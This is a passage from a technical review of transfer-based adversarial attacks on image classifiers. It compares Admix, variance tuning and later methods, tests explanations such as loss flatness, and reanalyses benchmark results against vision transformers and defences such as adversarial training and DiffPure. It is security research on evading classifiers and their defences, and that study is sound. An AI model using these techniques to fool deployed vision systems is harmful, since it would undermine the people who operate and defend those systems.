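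To measure this, they applied the transformations of six attacks to 1,000 photographs, making 21 copies of each. They recorded the responses of an early layer in a ResNet-18 and of the first block in a vision transformer. For each network, they computed how differently it responded to every pair of copies, and compared the two sets of differences. Block stretching had the smallest gap between the networks, 0.055, and the next smallest was 0.102.

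Block stretching also transferred best from the ResNet-18 to the vision transformer, but across all six attacks the size of the gap only weakly predicts success. SIA, an attack that transforms each block of the image separately, has the third-smallest gap but the lowest success rate against the transformer. The rank correlation between a small gap and a high success rate is 0.6, which means little with only six attacks. The paper also reports conflicting success rates for two attacks, and the correlation falls to about zero with the alternative figures.

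The same experiments give better evidence that the content of the copies matters. SIA's success rate against the transformer rose from 40.0% with ten copies to 51.9% with 101, but block stretching reached 63.0% with only ten.

For added noise, the ensemble explanation is equivalent to the smoothing explanation. The classifier $f(x+r)$ is the original $f$ shifted by $r$, so averaging the loss over many such classifiers gives exactly the smoothed loss. An experiment that uses only noise therefore cannot distinguish the effect of using several models from the effect of smoothing the loss surface. Resizing and block stretching do more than shift the classifier, so they offer a fairer test.

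### Moving towards decision boundaries

The Admix paper suggests that mixing a faint second image into a copy moves the copy towards a decision boundary. Its evidence is a comparison with CutMix, but this does little to isolate the effect because CutMix also removes part of the gradient.

In *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, Wang and Yin (2023) assume that two models with similar accuracy on the same data have similar decision boundaries. They suggest that the best place for an adversarial example is where the boundaries of several other classes meet. To illustrate this, they trained two linear classifiers on points in a plane from three categories. Starting from a point in Category I, an attacker can cross the first model's boundary in several places, but some of the resulting points fool only that model. A point in the region between Categories II and III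 fools both, because the second model would have to rank Category I above both of the others to classify it correctly.

Wang and Yin then attacked one randomly chosen point with MI-FGSM and with Admix, using five add-in points at a strength of 0.2 and no darkened copies. Admix's path bent towards the place where II and III meet.

The gradient of a linear classifier shows how this can happen. If the score of class $k$ is $w_k\cdot x$ and $p_k$ is its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

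$$\nabla_x J(x,y) = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(w_k-w_y).$$

Each term points from the true class towards another class, with a weight equal to that class's probability. Suppose the model gives Category I a probability of 0.90, II 0.09 and III 0.01. The gradient then weights II nine times as heavily as III. Adding a faint point from III might change the probabilities to 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12, and adding one from II might give 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The average weights over these two copies are 0.185 for II and 0.065 for III, a ratio of less than three to one, so the attack moves less directly towards II and more towards III.

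In this toy problem, every add-in comes from a category that borders the true one. An ImageNet attack draws at most thirty add-ins from 999 other classes, and most of those classes are unlikely answers for the image with or without the add-in. Adding a faint image of a volcano to a picture of a washer may leave the probability of "volcano" negligible, in which case the weights hardly change. If Admix works because of class boundaries, add-ins from the surrogate's next most likely classes should help more than add-ins from unlikely ones, but the Admix paper did not compare the two.

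In another test on real images, Wang and Yin mixed two images without favouring either, but computed the gradient using the label of the image under attack. Perturbations made this way on a ResNet-18 transferred to seven other networks better than those made by Admix without darkened copies. Wang and Yin take this as support for the boundary hypothesis, since a stronger mixture should move the copy further towards other classes. The result is equally consistent with the view that large disturbances help regardless of what they depict. It is also hard to reconcile with the Admix paper's claim that the image under attack must dominate the mixture.

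### Flat maxima

The most popular explanation concerns the shape of the loss surface. *LGV* (2022) describes the surrogate's and victim's loss surfaces as misaligned, with similar features in slightly different places. A perturbation at the top of a narrow peak on the surrogate may therefore miss the corresponding peak on the victim, while one on a broad peak probably still produces a high loss there.

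A surrogate's loss might have a narrow peak, where it is $6-8d^2$ at distance $d$ from the top, and a broad peak, where it is $5-d^2$. The narrow peak is higher. If the victim's loss surface is the same but shifted by 0.5, the victim's loss is 4 at the top of the surrogate's narrow peak and 4.75 at the top of the broad one. If the shift is only 0.2, the narrow peak still gives the higher loss, 5.68 compared with 4.96. Flatness should therefore matter more when the surrogate and victim differ more.

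Averaging steers the attack towards broad peaks in the loss because smoothing lowers narrow peaks more. But flatness alone doesn't help an attacker. As *LGV* points out, the flattest possible surface has zero gradient everywhere, so a gradient attack cannot move on it. An unaltered image that the surrogate classifies very confidently also lies in a flat region, where the loss is close to zero.

The evidence that flatness helps transfer is mostly correlational. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared several attacks by how much the surrogate's loss varied around their adversarial examples. On Inception-v3, transfer had a correlation of −1 with the standard deviation of the loss and −0.87 with the slope of the loss. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues also conclude that flat regions tend to improve transfer. But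 attacks that reach flat regions usually average many gradients, so these correlations do not show whether flatness causes transfer or only accompanies it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced an attack that penalises steep gradients, acknowledges that there is still no theory connecting flatness with transfer.

### When a flat region is not flat

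Later work disputes what "flat" should mean. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two measures over a neighbourhood $B$ of radius $\rho$. One is the largest drop in the loss, and the other is the steepest gradient multiplied by the radius:

$$\Psi_0(x)=\max_{x'\in B}\,[J(x)-J(x')],\qquad \Psi_1(x)=\rho\,\max_{x'\in B}\lVert\nabla J(x')\rVert_2.$$

They argue that either measure can be misleading on its own. If the radius is too small, $\Psi_0$ is small almost everywhere, including at a poor local peak. An attack based on finding small gradients can end at a level patch with sharp changes nearby, which they call deceptive flatness. They therefore use a weighted sum of the two measures.

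The measures are more closely related than this suggests, because the loss cannot fall by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope on the way. If $B$ is a ball of radius $\rho$, then $\Psi_0$ cannot exceed $\Psi_1$, and a small $\Psi_1$ rules out a large drop anywhere inside $B$. A small measured value can mislead only because sharp changes can lie just outside $B$ or between the few points where an attack samples it.

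The results of Zhang and colleagues' attack provide little evidence about which measure is right. At each step, the attack computes gradients at four nearby points for each of 20 random neighbours, or 80 gradients in total. The first version used the image's gradient plus the flatness penalty, and the combined gradient changed sign after about seven steps. They therefore added the gradients from the other three points directly, which greatly improved transfer. With their settings, the coefficient of the flatness penalty is about 0.003, and the four gradients have weights of 0.998, 1.002, 0.998 and 1.002 in the sum, so the attack very nearly takes a plain average.

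Existing attacks test flatness by moving to a nearby point in the locally sharpest direction. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) raises a different objection, that flatness at this point does not help the later steps of the attack.

### High loss against a flat region

In the peak example, the victim's loss depends on both the height and the width of the surrogate's peak. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanation on this, calling the search for a high loss "exploitation" and the search for a flat region "exploration". In the paper's plots, MI-FGSM reaches high but narrow peaks, while averaging over random neighbours finds flatter and lower ones. Penalising steep gradients leads to peaks that are flatter and lower still.

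Their remedy changes where the attack samples. Ordinary random sampling adds noise $\tilde p$ to the image in every direction. Gradient-guided sampling keeps the random size of the noise but takes its direction from the gradient at the previous sample:

$$\hat x_i = x + |\tilde p|\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_{i-1}).$$

They compared following only the latest gradient with random sampling and with following the sum of all earlier gradients in the same step. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, random sampling fooled eight other models on an average of 63.7% of images. Following the sum lowered this rate to 58.8%, and following only the latest gradient raised it to 79.9%. Success rates on the surrogate were 97.3%, 97.5% and 99.3%, in the same order. All three versions use the same number of samples, so extra computation cannot explain the difference.

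EMI-FGSM, which also samples along a line, had shown a similar pattern in 2021, when the previous gradient proved a better guide than accumulated momentum. Niu and colleagues explain that early samples have too much influence when the attack follows a sum, so later gradients closely resemble the average and add little to it. The resemblance is weaker when the attack follows the previous gradient instead.

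That measurement is equally consistent with the ensemble explanation, under which varied gradients should also help. Guided sampling also moves the centre of the neighbourhood. Random noise spreads the samples evenly around the image, while the guided samples lie on average 16 grey levels away from it per pixel, in the direction of a recent gradient. The attack therefore samples ahead in that direction as well as around the image, and the ablation does not separate the two effects.

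Niu and colleagues' results also suggest that a peak's height can matter less than its flatness. From ResNet-50, the attack that penalises steep gradients fooled the other eight models on 73.8% of images, ten percentage points more than random sampling, even though its peaks were lower. But it computes a second gradient at every sample, so averaging more gradients may explain part of the advantage.

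### What the theoretical bounds assume

Several papers try to replace these pictures with theorems. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that share few weaknesses, proves a lower bound on the probability that a targeted attack transfers:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-a)-(\eta_s+\eta_v)-\frac{\epsilon(1+a)+c_s(1-a)}{c_v+\epsilon}-\frac{\epsilon(1-a)}{c_v+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

Here $a$ is the attack's failure rate on the surrogate, $\eta_s$ and $\eta_v$ are the error rates of surrogate and victim on unaltered images, and $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. $S$ is the smallest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. The constants $c_s$ and $c_v$ compare the change in each model's loss with the size of its gradient:

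$$c_s=\max_x\frac{\Delta_s(x)+\tfrac12L\epsilon^2}{\lVert\nabla J_s(x,t)\rVert_2},\qquad c_v=\min_x\frac{\Delta_v(x)-\tfrac12L\epsilon^2}{\lVert\nabla J_v(x,t)\rVert_2}.$$

In these formulas, $t$ is the target label and $\Delta(x)$ is the lowest loss over all labels on the altered image, minus the loss for $t$ on the original. The theorem assumes that both models are smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves.

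As the gradients become more alike, $S$ rises and the bound improves. An upper bound also rises with similarity, though it additionally limits the size of the gradients and requires a sufficiently small perturbation. Smoothness tightens both bounds, so among smooth models gradient similarity largely determines transfer. Smoothness does not raise transfer by itself, and *TRS* uses the result to prevent transfer by training networks to be smooth and to have gradients at right angles.

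The lower bound gives a direction but not a useful number. If the surrogate and victim are the same network, every successful attack transfers. In that case $S$ is 1 and the last term of the bound disappears, but $c_s$ is at least as large as $c_v$, because $c_s$ is the maximum and $c_v$ the minimum of the same ratio, apart from a smoothness term that widens the difference. The guaranteed probability is therefore zero or less whenever $c_v+\epsilon$ is positive.

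The smoothness assumption also fails for the networks in most transfer experiments. Inception-v3 has kinks where its gradient jumps, so no finite $L$ exists. Averaging the surrogate's loss over noise added to the input makes that loss smooth. For a single input value, if the loss has a slope of at most $G$ in magnitude and the noise is uniform between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, the slope of the averaged loss changes at a rate of at most $G/\rho$. But the theorem also requires a smooth victim, and the attacker cannot smooth the victim.

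*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives another lower bound from smoothness and gradient similarity, and applies it to adversarially trained surrogates. Stronger adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less like those of ordinary networks, so perturbations should transfer best from a surrogate with a little adversarial training. *The Scissors Effect* reproduced this with MI-FGSM and ResNet-50 surrogates. The attack succeeded against Swin-B, a vision transformer, 41.2% of the time with the ordinary surrogate, 88.4% with one trained against perturbations of half a grey level, and 44.4% with one trained against perturbations of 8 grey levels.

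Zhang and colleagues' bound connects transfer with flatness directly. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the surrogate's and the victim's loss anywhere in the neighbourhood. Then for every neighbour $x'$,

$$J_v(x')\;\ge\;J_s(x')-D\;\ge\;J_s(x)-\Psi_0(x)-D.$$

A high surrogate loss in a flat region therefore guarantees a high victim loss if $D$ is small, but $D$ is large exactly when an attack fails to transfer. If the surrogate's loss is 12 and the victim's is 0.1, then $D$ is at least 11.9, and the lower bound on the victim's loss is at most 0.1, however flat the region. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a theorem with a similar condition, in which flatness improves transfer once the attacker has controlled the difference between surrogate and victim. The paper controls this difference by using a varied set of surrogates.

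### Measurements that could separate the explanations

The bounds give a reason to measure whether averaging brings the surrogate's gradient closer to the victim's. Wu and colleagues did this for noise in 2018 and found that it does. *The Scissors Effect* has since reported similar measurements for random resizing, on both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. Comparing the two kinds of surrogate can help explain why averaging works, because the gradients of adversarially trained networks hardly change when the image changes by a grey level. Averaging should do little for these networks if it works by removing erratic variation from the gradient, but it should still help them if varied copies help simply because they resemble extra models.

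The fact that resizing weakens attacks from adversarially trained surrogates therefore favours the noise-removal explanation. Resizing also made the signs of an ordinary ResNet-50's gradient match those of all three victims' gradients slightly better. For adversarially trained surrogates, the match got worse in eight of nine surrogate-victim pairs, but most of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

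The paper then separated two effects of resizing. Averaging over 20 resized copies shifted the gradient by a similar amount in ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. It also changed the gradient's random variance, which fell to between 4% and 52% of that of a single gradient under tiny noise for all six ordinary surrogates, but rose for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones. On this account, resizing always makes the gradient's direction somewhat less accurate, and makes up for this only where there is noise to remove.

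*The Scissors Effect* calls this a candidate mechanism, but some of the paper's data don't fit it. The attack uses one resized copy per step, not 20. With a single copy, the variance would be 20 times larger and would exceed that of the plain gradient for five of the six ordinary surrogates, yet resizing helped all six. Momentum averages over steps and may make up some of the difference. The ninth adversarially trained surrogate has noisy gradients like those of an ordinary network, so resizing should have helped it, but its success rate fell by 6.6 points. A predictor that the paper derived from the theory and fixed in advance gave the right direction for only two of seven new surrogates.

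It is also unclear whether the result extends to Admix. On one adversarially trained ResNet-50, two independent estimates of the gradient had a consistency of 0.974 without any transformation and 0.583 with Admix, so Admix added variation where there was almost none to remove. It still raised the success rate against Swin-B from 42.2% to 44.3%, about the same gain as when the perturbations were made on an ordinary ResNet-50 (23.9% to 25.6%). Differences of about two points on 1,000 images are weak evidence, but they do not resemble the reversal seen with resizing. Noise removal may explain why averaging over noisy copies works but only partly explain why mixing in other images does.

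A better test of whether flatness predicts transfer would compare attacks that compute the same number of gradients and reach the same loss on the surrogate, but end in regions of different flatness. Niu and colleagues equalised the number of samples in their ablation, but their guided version changed both the height and the shape of the peak. Also measuring how well each attack aligns with the victim's gradient would show whether flatness still predicts transfer among equally aligned attacks.

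## How much do the methods gain on current models and defences?

In 2021, researchers tested Admix and variance tuning mainly on convolutional networks of the Inception family and on three defended versions of them. Vision transformers were new then, and stronger defences have appeared since. In a February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks against a wider set of models. Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's first author, also led the papers on Admix and variance tuning, but neither method ranks near the top. By average success rate, variance tuning comes twelfth of 27 gradient-based attacks, and Admix twelfth of 19 attacks that transform the input.

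### The 2026 benchmark

The surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2016. As in the 2021 tests, each attack takes ten steps of 1.6 grey levels with a budget of 16. It perturbs 1,000 photographs from a set compatible with ImageNet, resized to 224 pixels a side. Wang and colleagues then show the results to thirteen models:

- four convolutional networks: ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3;
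- four vision transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin;
- five defended systems, among them an adversarially trained model and DiffPure, which cleans up images before classification.

The newest undefended model dates from 2021 and the newest defence from 2022, so even this benchmark says little about the latest classifiers.

The table below gives success rates (%) for the four most relevant attacks. SIM and Admix are each combined with MI-FGSM. The second column of averages excludes the surrogate model.

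| Attack | Average of 13 models | Average of 12 victims | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| SIM | 47.9 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 17.7 |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 52.7 | 48.8 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 | 22.9 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 53.0 | 32.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 20.7 |

The published averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50, which all four attacks fool on at least 99.6% of images. Those results don't measure transfer, and excluding them lowers the averages by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points. The order of the attacks stays the same, and the gaps between them widen slightly because all four score about 100% on ResNet-50. Across the twelve remaining models, variance tuning adds 15.7 points to MI-FGSM's average success rate and Admix adds 19.9.

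Those gains depend heavily on the kind of victim, as the averages for each group show.

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| SIM | 62.2 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Variance tuning | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| Admix | 75.1 | 50.6 | 41.7 |

Admix leads variance tuning by 10 points on convolutional networks, by 4 on transformers and by less than 1 on defences. At the published settings, Admix uses 15 gradients per step and variance tuning uses 21, so extra computation does not explain Admix's lead. Variance tuning and SIM were level in 2021, but variance tuning now leads SIM by 8.5 points on transformers. This may be because random noise removes more of what is specific to a convolutional surrogate than darkening does, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

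Both methods more than double MI-FGSM's success rate against ViT, a standard vision transformer, but still fail on about two thirds of the images. This is a modest result for attacks that only have to cause any wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues class Admix as an input transformation and variance tuning as a gradient-based attack, and they advise against comparing attacks from different categories, which would rule out comparing 56.6% with 52.7%. But this division is partly a choice of labels. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) group variance tuning with Admix, as input augmentation by random noise. The algebra supports this grouping, since variance tuning comes close to averaging gradients over noisy copies, and both methods build on MI-FGSM.

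### How much of the adversarially trained column is attack?

MI-FGSM appears to do better against the adversarially trained model (40.6%) than against the undefended Inception-v3 (37.4%) or Swin (28.1%). The four attacks also score almost the same against the adversarially trained model, although their scores differ widely against every undefended victim. Both results occur because the success rate counts every misclassified image, including those that the model gets wrong without any perturbation.

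In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) introduced the training method that the benchmark cites for this model. For each training image, their method picks a random starting point within the budget, takes a single signed step of 1.25 times the budget, clips the result back into range and trains the network on it. They found that this made networks about as robust as the usual training with many-step attacks, with a fraction of the computation.

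The robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. A ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained with a budget of 2 grey levels misclassifies 39.1% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and one trained with a budget of 4 misclassifies 44.55%. The benchmark does not specify which model it used, but the second is unlikely, because most of the attacks score below that model's error rate without any attack.

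If the clean error is 39.1%, the attacks themselves contribute very little:

| Attack | Score | Score minus clean error |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 1.5 |
| SIM | 40.8 | 1.7 |
| Variance tuning | 41.9 | 2.8 |
| Admix | 41.8 | 2.7 |

The subtraction is approximate, because Wong and colleagues measured the clean error on a different set of photographs. The lowest score of any untargeted attack against this model in the benchmark is 38.4%, so the model's clean error on the benchmark's 1,000 images is probably no higher than about that. It is probably not much lower either, because I-FGSM and Admix are only 2.1 points apart against this model, compared with 50 points against Inception-v3 (17.7% and 67.7%). Such a small gap would be surprising if the attacks caused a large share of the errors.

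The adversarially trained model can be fooled. When Wong and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50 directly, using its own gradients and a budget of only 2 grey levels, its accuracy fell from 60.90% to 43.43%. This loss of 17.5 points is about six times what Admix seems to achieve by transfer with eight times the budget. Perturbations that transfer to the model also exist, but Admix and variance tuning mostly fail to find them when run on an ordinary ResNet-50. In the 2026 benchmark, an attack that first fine-tunes the surrogate scores 70.8% against the adversarially trained model.

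In 2021, variance tuning gained about 20 points over MI-FGSM against the first adversarially trained network tested, which was the strongest evidence for it over its rivals. All three defended networks in that test came from Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 work. Wong and colleagues note that the random start and step size used there do not produce models that withstand a full-strength PGD attack. The 2021 gains may therefore apply more to an early, weaker form of adversarial training than to adversarial training in general.

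### The other four defences

With randomised smoothing, too, most of the errors would probably occur even without an attack. I-FGSM, which hardly transfers at all, scores 26.2% against this defence, while variance tuning scores 30.5% and Admix 30.1%.

The results differ considerably for HGD, a denoiser that tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier processes the image. MI-FGSM succeeds on 17.9% of images, variance tuning on 47.5% and Admix on 50.7%. Clean errors can explain few of these successes, because the weakest attack in the benchmark succeeds on only 1.4% of images. HGD alone accounts for nearly two thirds of each method's average gain over MI-FGSM across the five defences. Success rates on HGD rise from attack to attack much as they do on Swin, so HGD behaves rather like an undefended network against better transfer attacks.

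NRP, another network that purifies images, is the easiest of the five to defeat. Admix reaches 65.1% and variance tuning 61.3%, but MI-FGSM already reaches 58.5%. I-FGSM reaches 42.3%, which is higher than its score against any undefended victim. This may be because the classifier behind the purifier resembles the surrogate, or because the purifier itself damages some images. Either way, the high scores do not show that Admix and variance tuning have an advantage specific to NRP.

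DiffPure adds noise to the image and then restores it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the restoration removes both. Variance tuning succeeds against DiffPure on 22.9% of images and Admix on 20.7%, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. TIM does better than either, at 32.3%, although its average over all thirteen models is only 38.8%. TIM blurs the gradient, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together, and these broad changes may survive the noise better than fine ones.

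Zhao and colleagues were more critical of DiffPure. They tested 23 attacks against nine defences on 5,000 images and concluded that DiffPure gives "a false sense of (white-box) security", since transfer attacks largely bypass it. Their conclusion rests on attacks whose perturbations have recognisable, meaningful structure, which the diffusion model is less likely to remove. This is consistent with the low scores of Admix and variance tuning, because DiffPure can stop those two methods on most images and still be weak against another kind of attack.

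### A search for the best combination

An attacker can also combine transformations. In 2023, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* used its benchmark, TA-Bench, to search for the best combination. It tried every permitted combination of random resizing, shifting, SIM's scaling, Admix, added noise and the random removal of patches of the perturbation, together with different forms of momentum and look-ahead. To limit computation, each attack made only one altered copy per step, so every combination computed the same number of gradients.

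The ten surrogates, the budget of 8 and the 100 steps are the same as in the benchmark's comparison of variance tuning with a plain average. The measure is again the victims' average accuracy, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Because every victim classified all 5,000 photographs correctly before the attack, the success rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

| Attack, one copy per step | Victims' accuracy (%) | Success rate (%) |
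|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.58 | 8.42 |
| Best combination: noise, patch removal, resizing, shifting and look-ahead | 42.42 | 57.58 |
| The same with SIM's scaling | 43.12 | 56.88 |
| The same with Admix, including the scaling | 44.11 | 55.89 |

The best combination raises the success rate almost sevenfold without computing any extra gradients. The type of momentum hardly matters: the victims' accuracy is 42.42% with PI-FGSM's look-ahead, which follows the previous gradient, 42.45% with NI-FGSM's look-ahead, and 42.46% with ordinary momentum. The search also used shifted images instead of TIM's shortcut of blurring the gradient, because shifting worked better. This supports the earlier doubt about whether blurring the gradient approximates shifting the image.

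Adding SIM to the best combination made the attack 0.7 points weaker, and adding Admix made it 1.7 points weaker, so Admix did one point worse than SIM in this test. The earlier discussion of Admix wrongly described the figures for these two attacks, 43.12% and 44.11%, as success rates. They are accuracies, so a higher figure means a weaker attack.

TA-Bench's explanation is that combining patch removal with scaling or mixing alters the copy so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training images. Scaling can do this, since at the darkest of Admix's five scales no pixel has a value above about 19 out of 255. Patch removal is a less obvious cause, because it deletes parts of the perturbation, not of the photograph, and so returns the affected patches to their original state.

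Noise in the gradient might also explain the loss. Changing a missing patch of the perturbation has no effect on the copy, so the gradient there is zero and each step has less information. The random scale and add-in image also make the remaining gradient more variable, and a step that uses only one copy can't average this variation out. Running the same combinations with ten or twenty copies per step would help to separate the explanations. Admix should recover if noise is the problem, but averaging more copies should not help much if they are too unnatural.

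The loss also depends on the settings. The search used the default strength of every transformation because there were too many combinations to tune them. Mixing in the other image more faintly, or using a narrower range of scales, might work better alongside many other transformations. The result therefore shows only that mixing in other images at the default settings added nothing to an attack that already altered its copies in several other ways.

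The choice of surrogate mattered far more. With the best combination, victim models kept an average accuracy of 32.74% when the surrogate was ViT-B and 58.62% when it was Inception-v3. Inception-v3, the surrogate for most of the 2021 results for Admix and variance tuning, was the worst of the ten. An attacker could lower the victims' accuracy by about 26 points by replacing it with ViT-B, more than variance tuning or Admix adds to MI-FGSM on the 2026 benchmark.

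### What distorts the comparisons

Unequal numbers of gradients probably distort comparisons more than anything else. Zhao and colleagues found that DIM overtook Admix, SIM and variance tuning once every method used the same number of copies. The 2026 results are consistent with this. DIM, with one randomly resized copy per step, averages 49.6%, slightly more than SIM's 47.9% and less than Admix's 56.6%. DEM, a 2020 attack that predates Admix and averages gradients over several resized copies, reaches 68.1%, more than 11 points above Admix. DEM also uses a different set of sizes from DIM, so the extra copies may not account for the whole difference between the two.

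The same problem affects one of Wang and colleagues' conclusions. They observe that some later gradient-based attacks, such as AI-FGTM, do not beat variance tuning, and cite this as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier papers. But AI-FGTM computes one gradient per step, while variance tuning at its published settings computes 21. The fair comparison is with MI-FGSM, which also does better than AI-FGTM, at 38.3% against 36.3%.

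Zhao and colleagues found that about half of the papers they reviewed test a new method by adding it to an old one and comparing the result with the old one alone. This shows whether the new method adds something, but not whether it is better than the old one. The result also depends on how strong the old attack was. On TA-Bench, adding NAA, an attack on the surrogate's intermediate signals, to I-FGSM cut the victims' accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%. Adding it to the best combination of transformations raised accuracy slightly, from 42.42% to 42.60%. In 2021 tests, variance tuning's gain on ordinary victims also shrank, from 26 points to 5, when the attack already used three input transformations.

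Many papers also skip the preprocessing that victims apply in normal use. For a ResNet-50, TA-Bench resizes the altered image to 256 by 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which cancels some of the finer changes, and cropping removes the perturbation near the edges. With I-FGSM and a ResNet-50 surrogate, the victims misclassified an average of 13.84% of the altered images without the preprocessing and 12.21% with it, so skipping it overstates the attack's success rate by about an eighth. In the 2026 benchmark, the images are already at their final size of 224 pixels when the attack begins, so the perturbation reaches most victims intact if they don't resize the images again.

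Tests also leave out rounding. Image files store whole pixel values, whereas an attack computes with fractions, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. For the standard attack, rounding alone should make little difference. After ten steps of 1.6 up or down, a pixel that started at a whole value has moved by 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 grey levels, so rounding shifts it by at most 0.4. Saving as JPG is a much harsher test, because JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the Admix paper counted it among the defences. Results from PNG and JPG files would therefore not be comparable, even though both formats follow the recommendation.

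Results also depend on which trained version of a network a researcher uses, so the architecture's name alone does not identify the model. Torchvision, a widely used library of image models, has updated its ResNets with weights trained on more heavily altered images, and Wang and colleagues report that the new versions are more robust. An attack tested on the old weights therefore looks stronger than it would against the current ones. Training affects surrogates too. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture and differ only in training. When each was the surrogate for the best combination on TA-Bench plus one transformer-specific attack, victims were 35.93%, 18.61% and 24.70% accurate respectively.

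Even a shared perturbation budget does not make comparisons between attacks fair, because it limits the largest change to any pixel but not how many pixels change by that much. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks under the same limit using five measures of visibility and found that almost all transfer attacks were easier to see than plain PGD. The attacks that transferred better also tended to be more visible. Part of a method's gain may therefore come from using more of the budget, as Dong and colleagues suspected of momentum in 2017. The 2026 benchmark reports success rates but not visibility, so it cannot show how much of the gain from Admix or variance tuning comes from this.

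## How have later methods changed the mixing and the sampling?

Most of the attacks that now outrank Admix and variance tuning still repeatedly compute gradients on altered copies of the image, average them, and take a signed step with momentum. They differ in how they make the copies. Some mix in other images more strongly or more selectively. Others place the noisy neighbours deliberately instead of at random, or cut up, turn and tilt the image.

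The table gives success rates (%) from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their paper does not list the number of gradients per step, so those counts come from other papers and may not match the benchmark's settings exactly.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Average of 13 models | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance tuning | 21 | 52.7 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
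| Admix | 15 | 56.6 | 32.5 | 41.8 |
| GRA | about 20 | 67.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| PGN | about 40 | 70.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| SIA | 20 | 71.1 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| BSR | 20 | 74.0 | 54.3 | 44.8 |
| L2T | up to 225 | 76.4 | 63.2 | 48.6 |
| MEF | 20 | 77.5 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | about 200 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

OPS has the best result in every column, but it computes about ten times as many gradients as MEF, which has the second-highest average. The averages include results on the surrogate. The adversarially trained model probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the images without any attack.

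### Mixing in more of the other image, or only part of it

Admix adds the second image at a strength of only 0.2. Wang and Yin argue that this limit holds the attack back. Their own attack, MIST, blends the two images as mixup does:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,S(x_2),$$

where $S$ shifts the second image by a random amount and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0.2 and 0.8. A copy can therefore consist mostly of the other image. As in Wang and Yin's test of the boundary hypothesis, the gradient uses only the label of the image under attack.

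With each of eight ordinary networks used in turn as the surrogate, MIST had an average success rate of 87.9%, compared with 69.7% for Admix. But MIST used 30 copies per step and Admix 15. MIST saves some computation by attacking two images at once, because both share a single forward pass, which computes the network's output. Each image still needs its own backward pass, which computes the gradient, for every copy. MIST's 18-point gain therefore came with twice as many backward passes per image as Admix.

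Mixed-frequency inputs (MFI) take only the high frequencies from other images, which carry edges and fine texture, and not their broad shapes and colours. US-MM scales the brightness of the image and then multiplies it by a mask that carries features of another class. By the chain rule, a mask value of $m$ at a pixel multiplies the gradient there by $m$, so each copy emphasises different pixels, whereas Admix adds the other image and so scales the gradient equally everywhere.

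On the benchmark, US-MM averages 63.9% and MFI 67.8%, both well above Admix. MFI does especially well against two defences that add noise to the image, scoring 44.7% against randomised smoothing and 46.5% against DiffPure. Of the 19 attacks that transform the input, only OPS does better against either defence.

The style transfer method (STM), which mixes the image with a restyled version of itself, averages 73.0% and outperforms Admix, US-MM and MFI. The Admix experiments left open whether the added picture has to show another class. STM's added picture has the same content as the original, so its result fits the view that a varied, picture-like disturbance is enough, although the benchmark does not equalise the number of copies.

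### Choosing the neighbours

Variance tuning is a weak baseline for sampling methods. In an ablation by Niu and colleagues, a plain average of gradients over 20 random neighbours had a success rate of 63.7% on other models, compared with 48.1% for variance tuning with the same number of neighbours. This comparison fills two gaps in the 2023 control experiment by using momentum in both attacks and including three adversarially trained models among the eight victims. Wider noise may explain part of the difference, because the plain average drew its noise from a range of 32 grey levels, while variance tuning normally uses 24.

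The gradient relevance attack (GRA) combines the image's own gradient with the average gradient of its neighbours according to how similar the two are, and takes smaller steps where the sign of the gradient keeps flipping. It reached 70.5% in the same test, about seven points above the plain average, with almost the same amount of computation.

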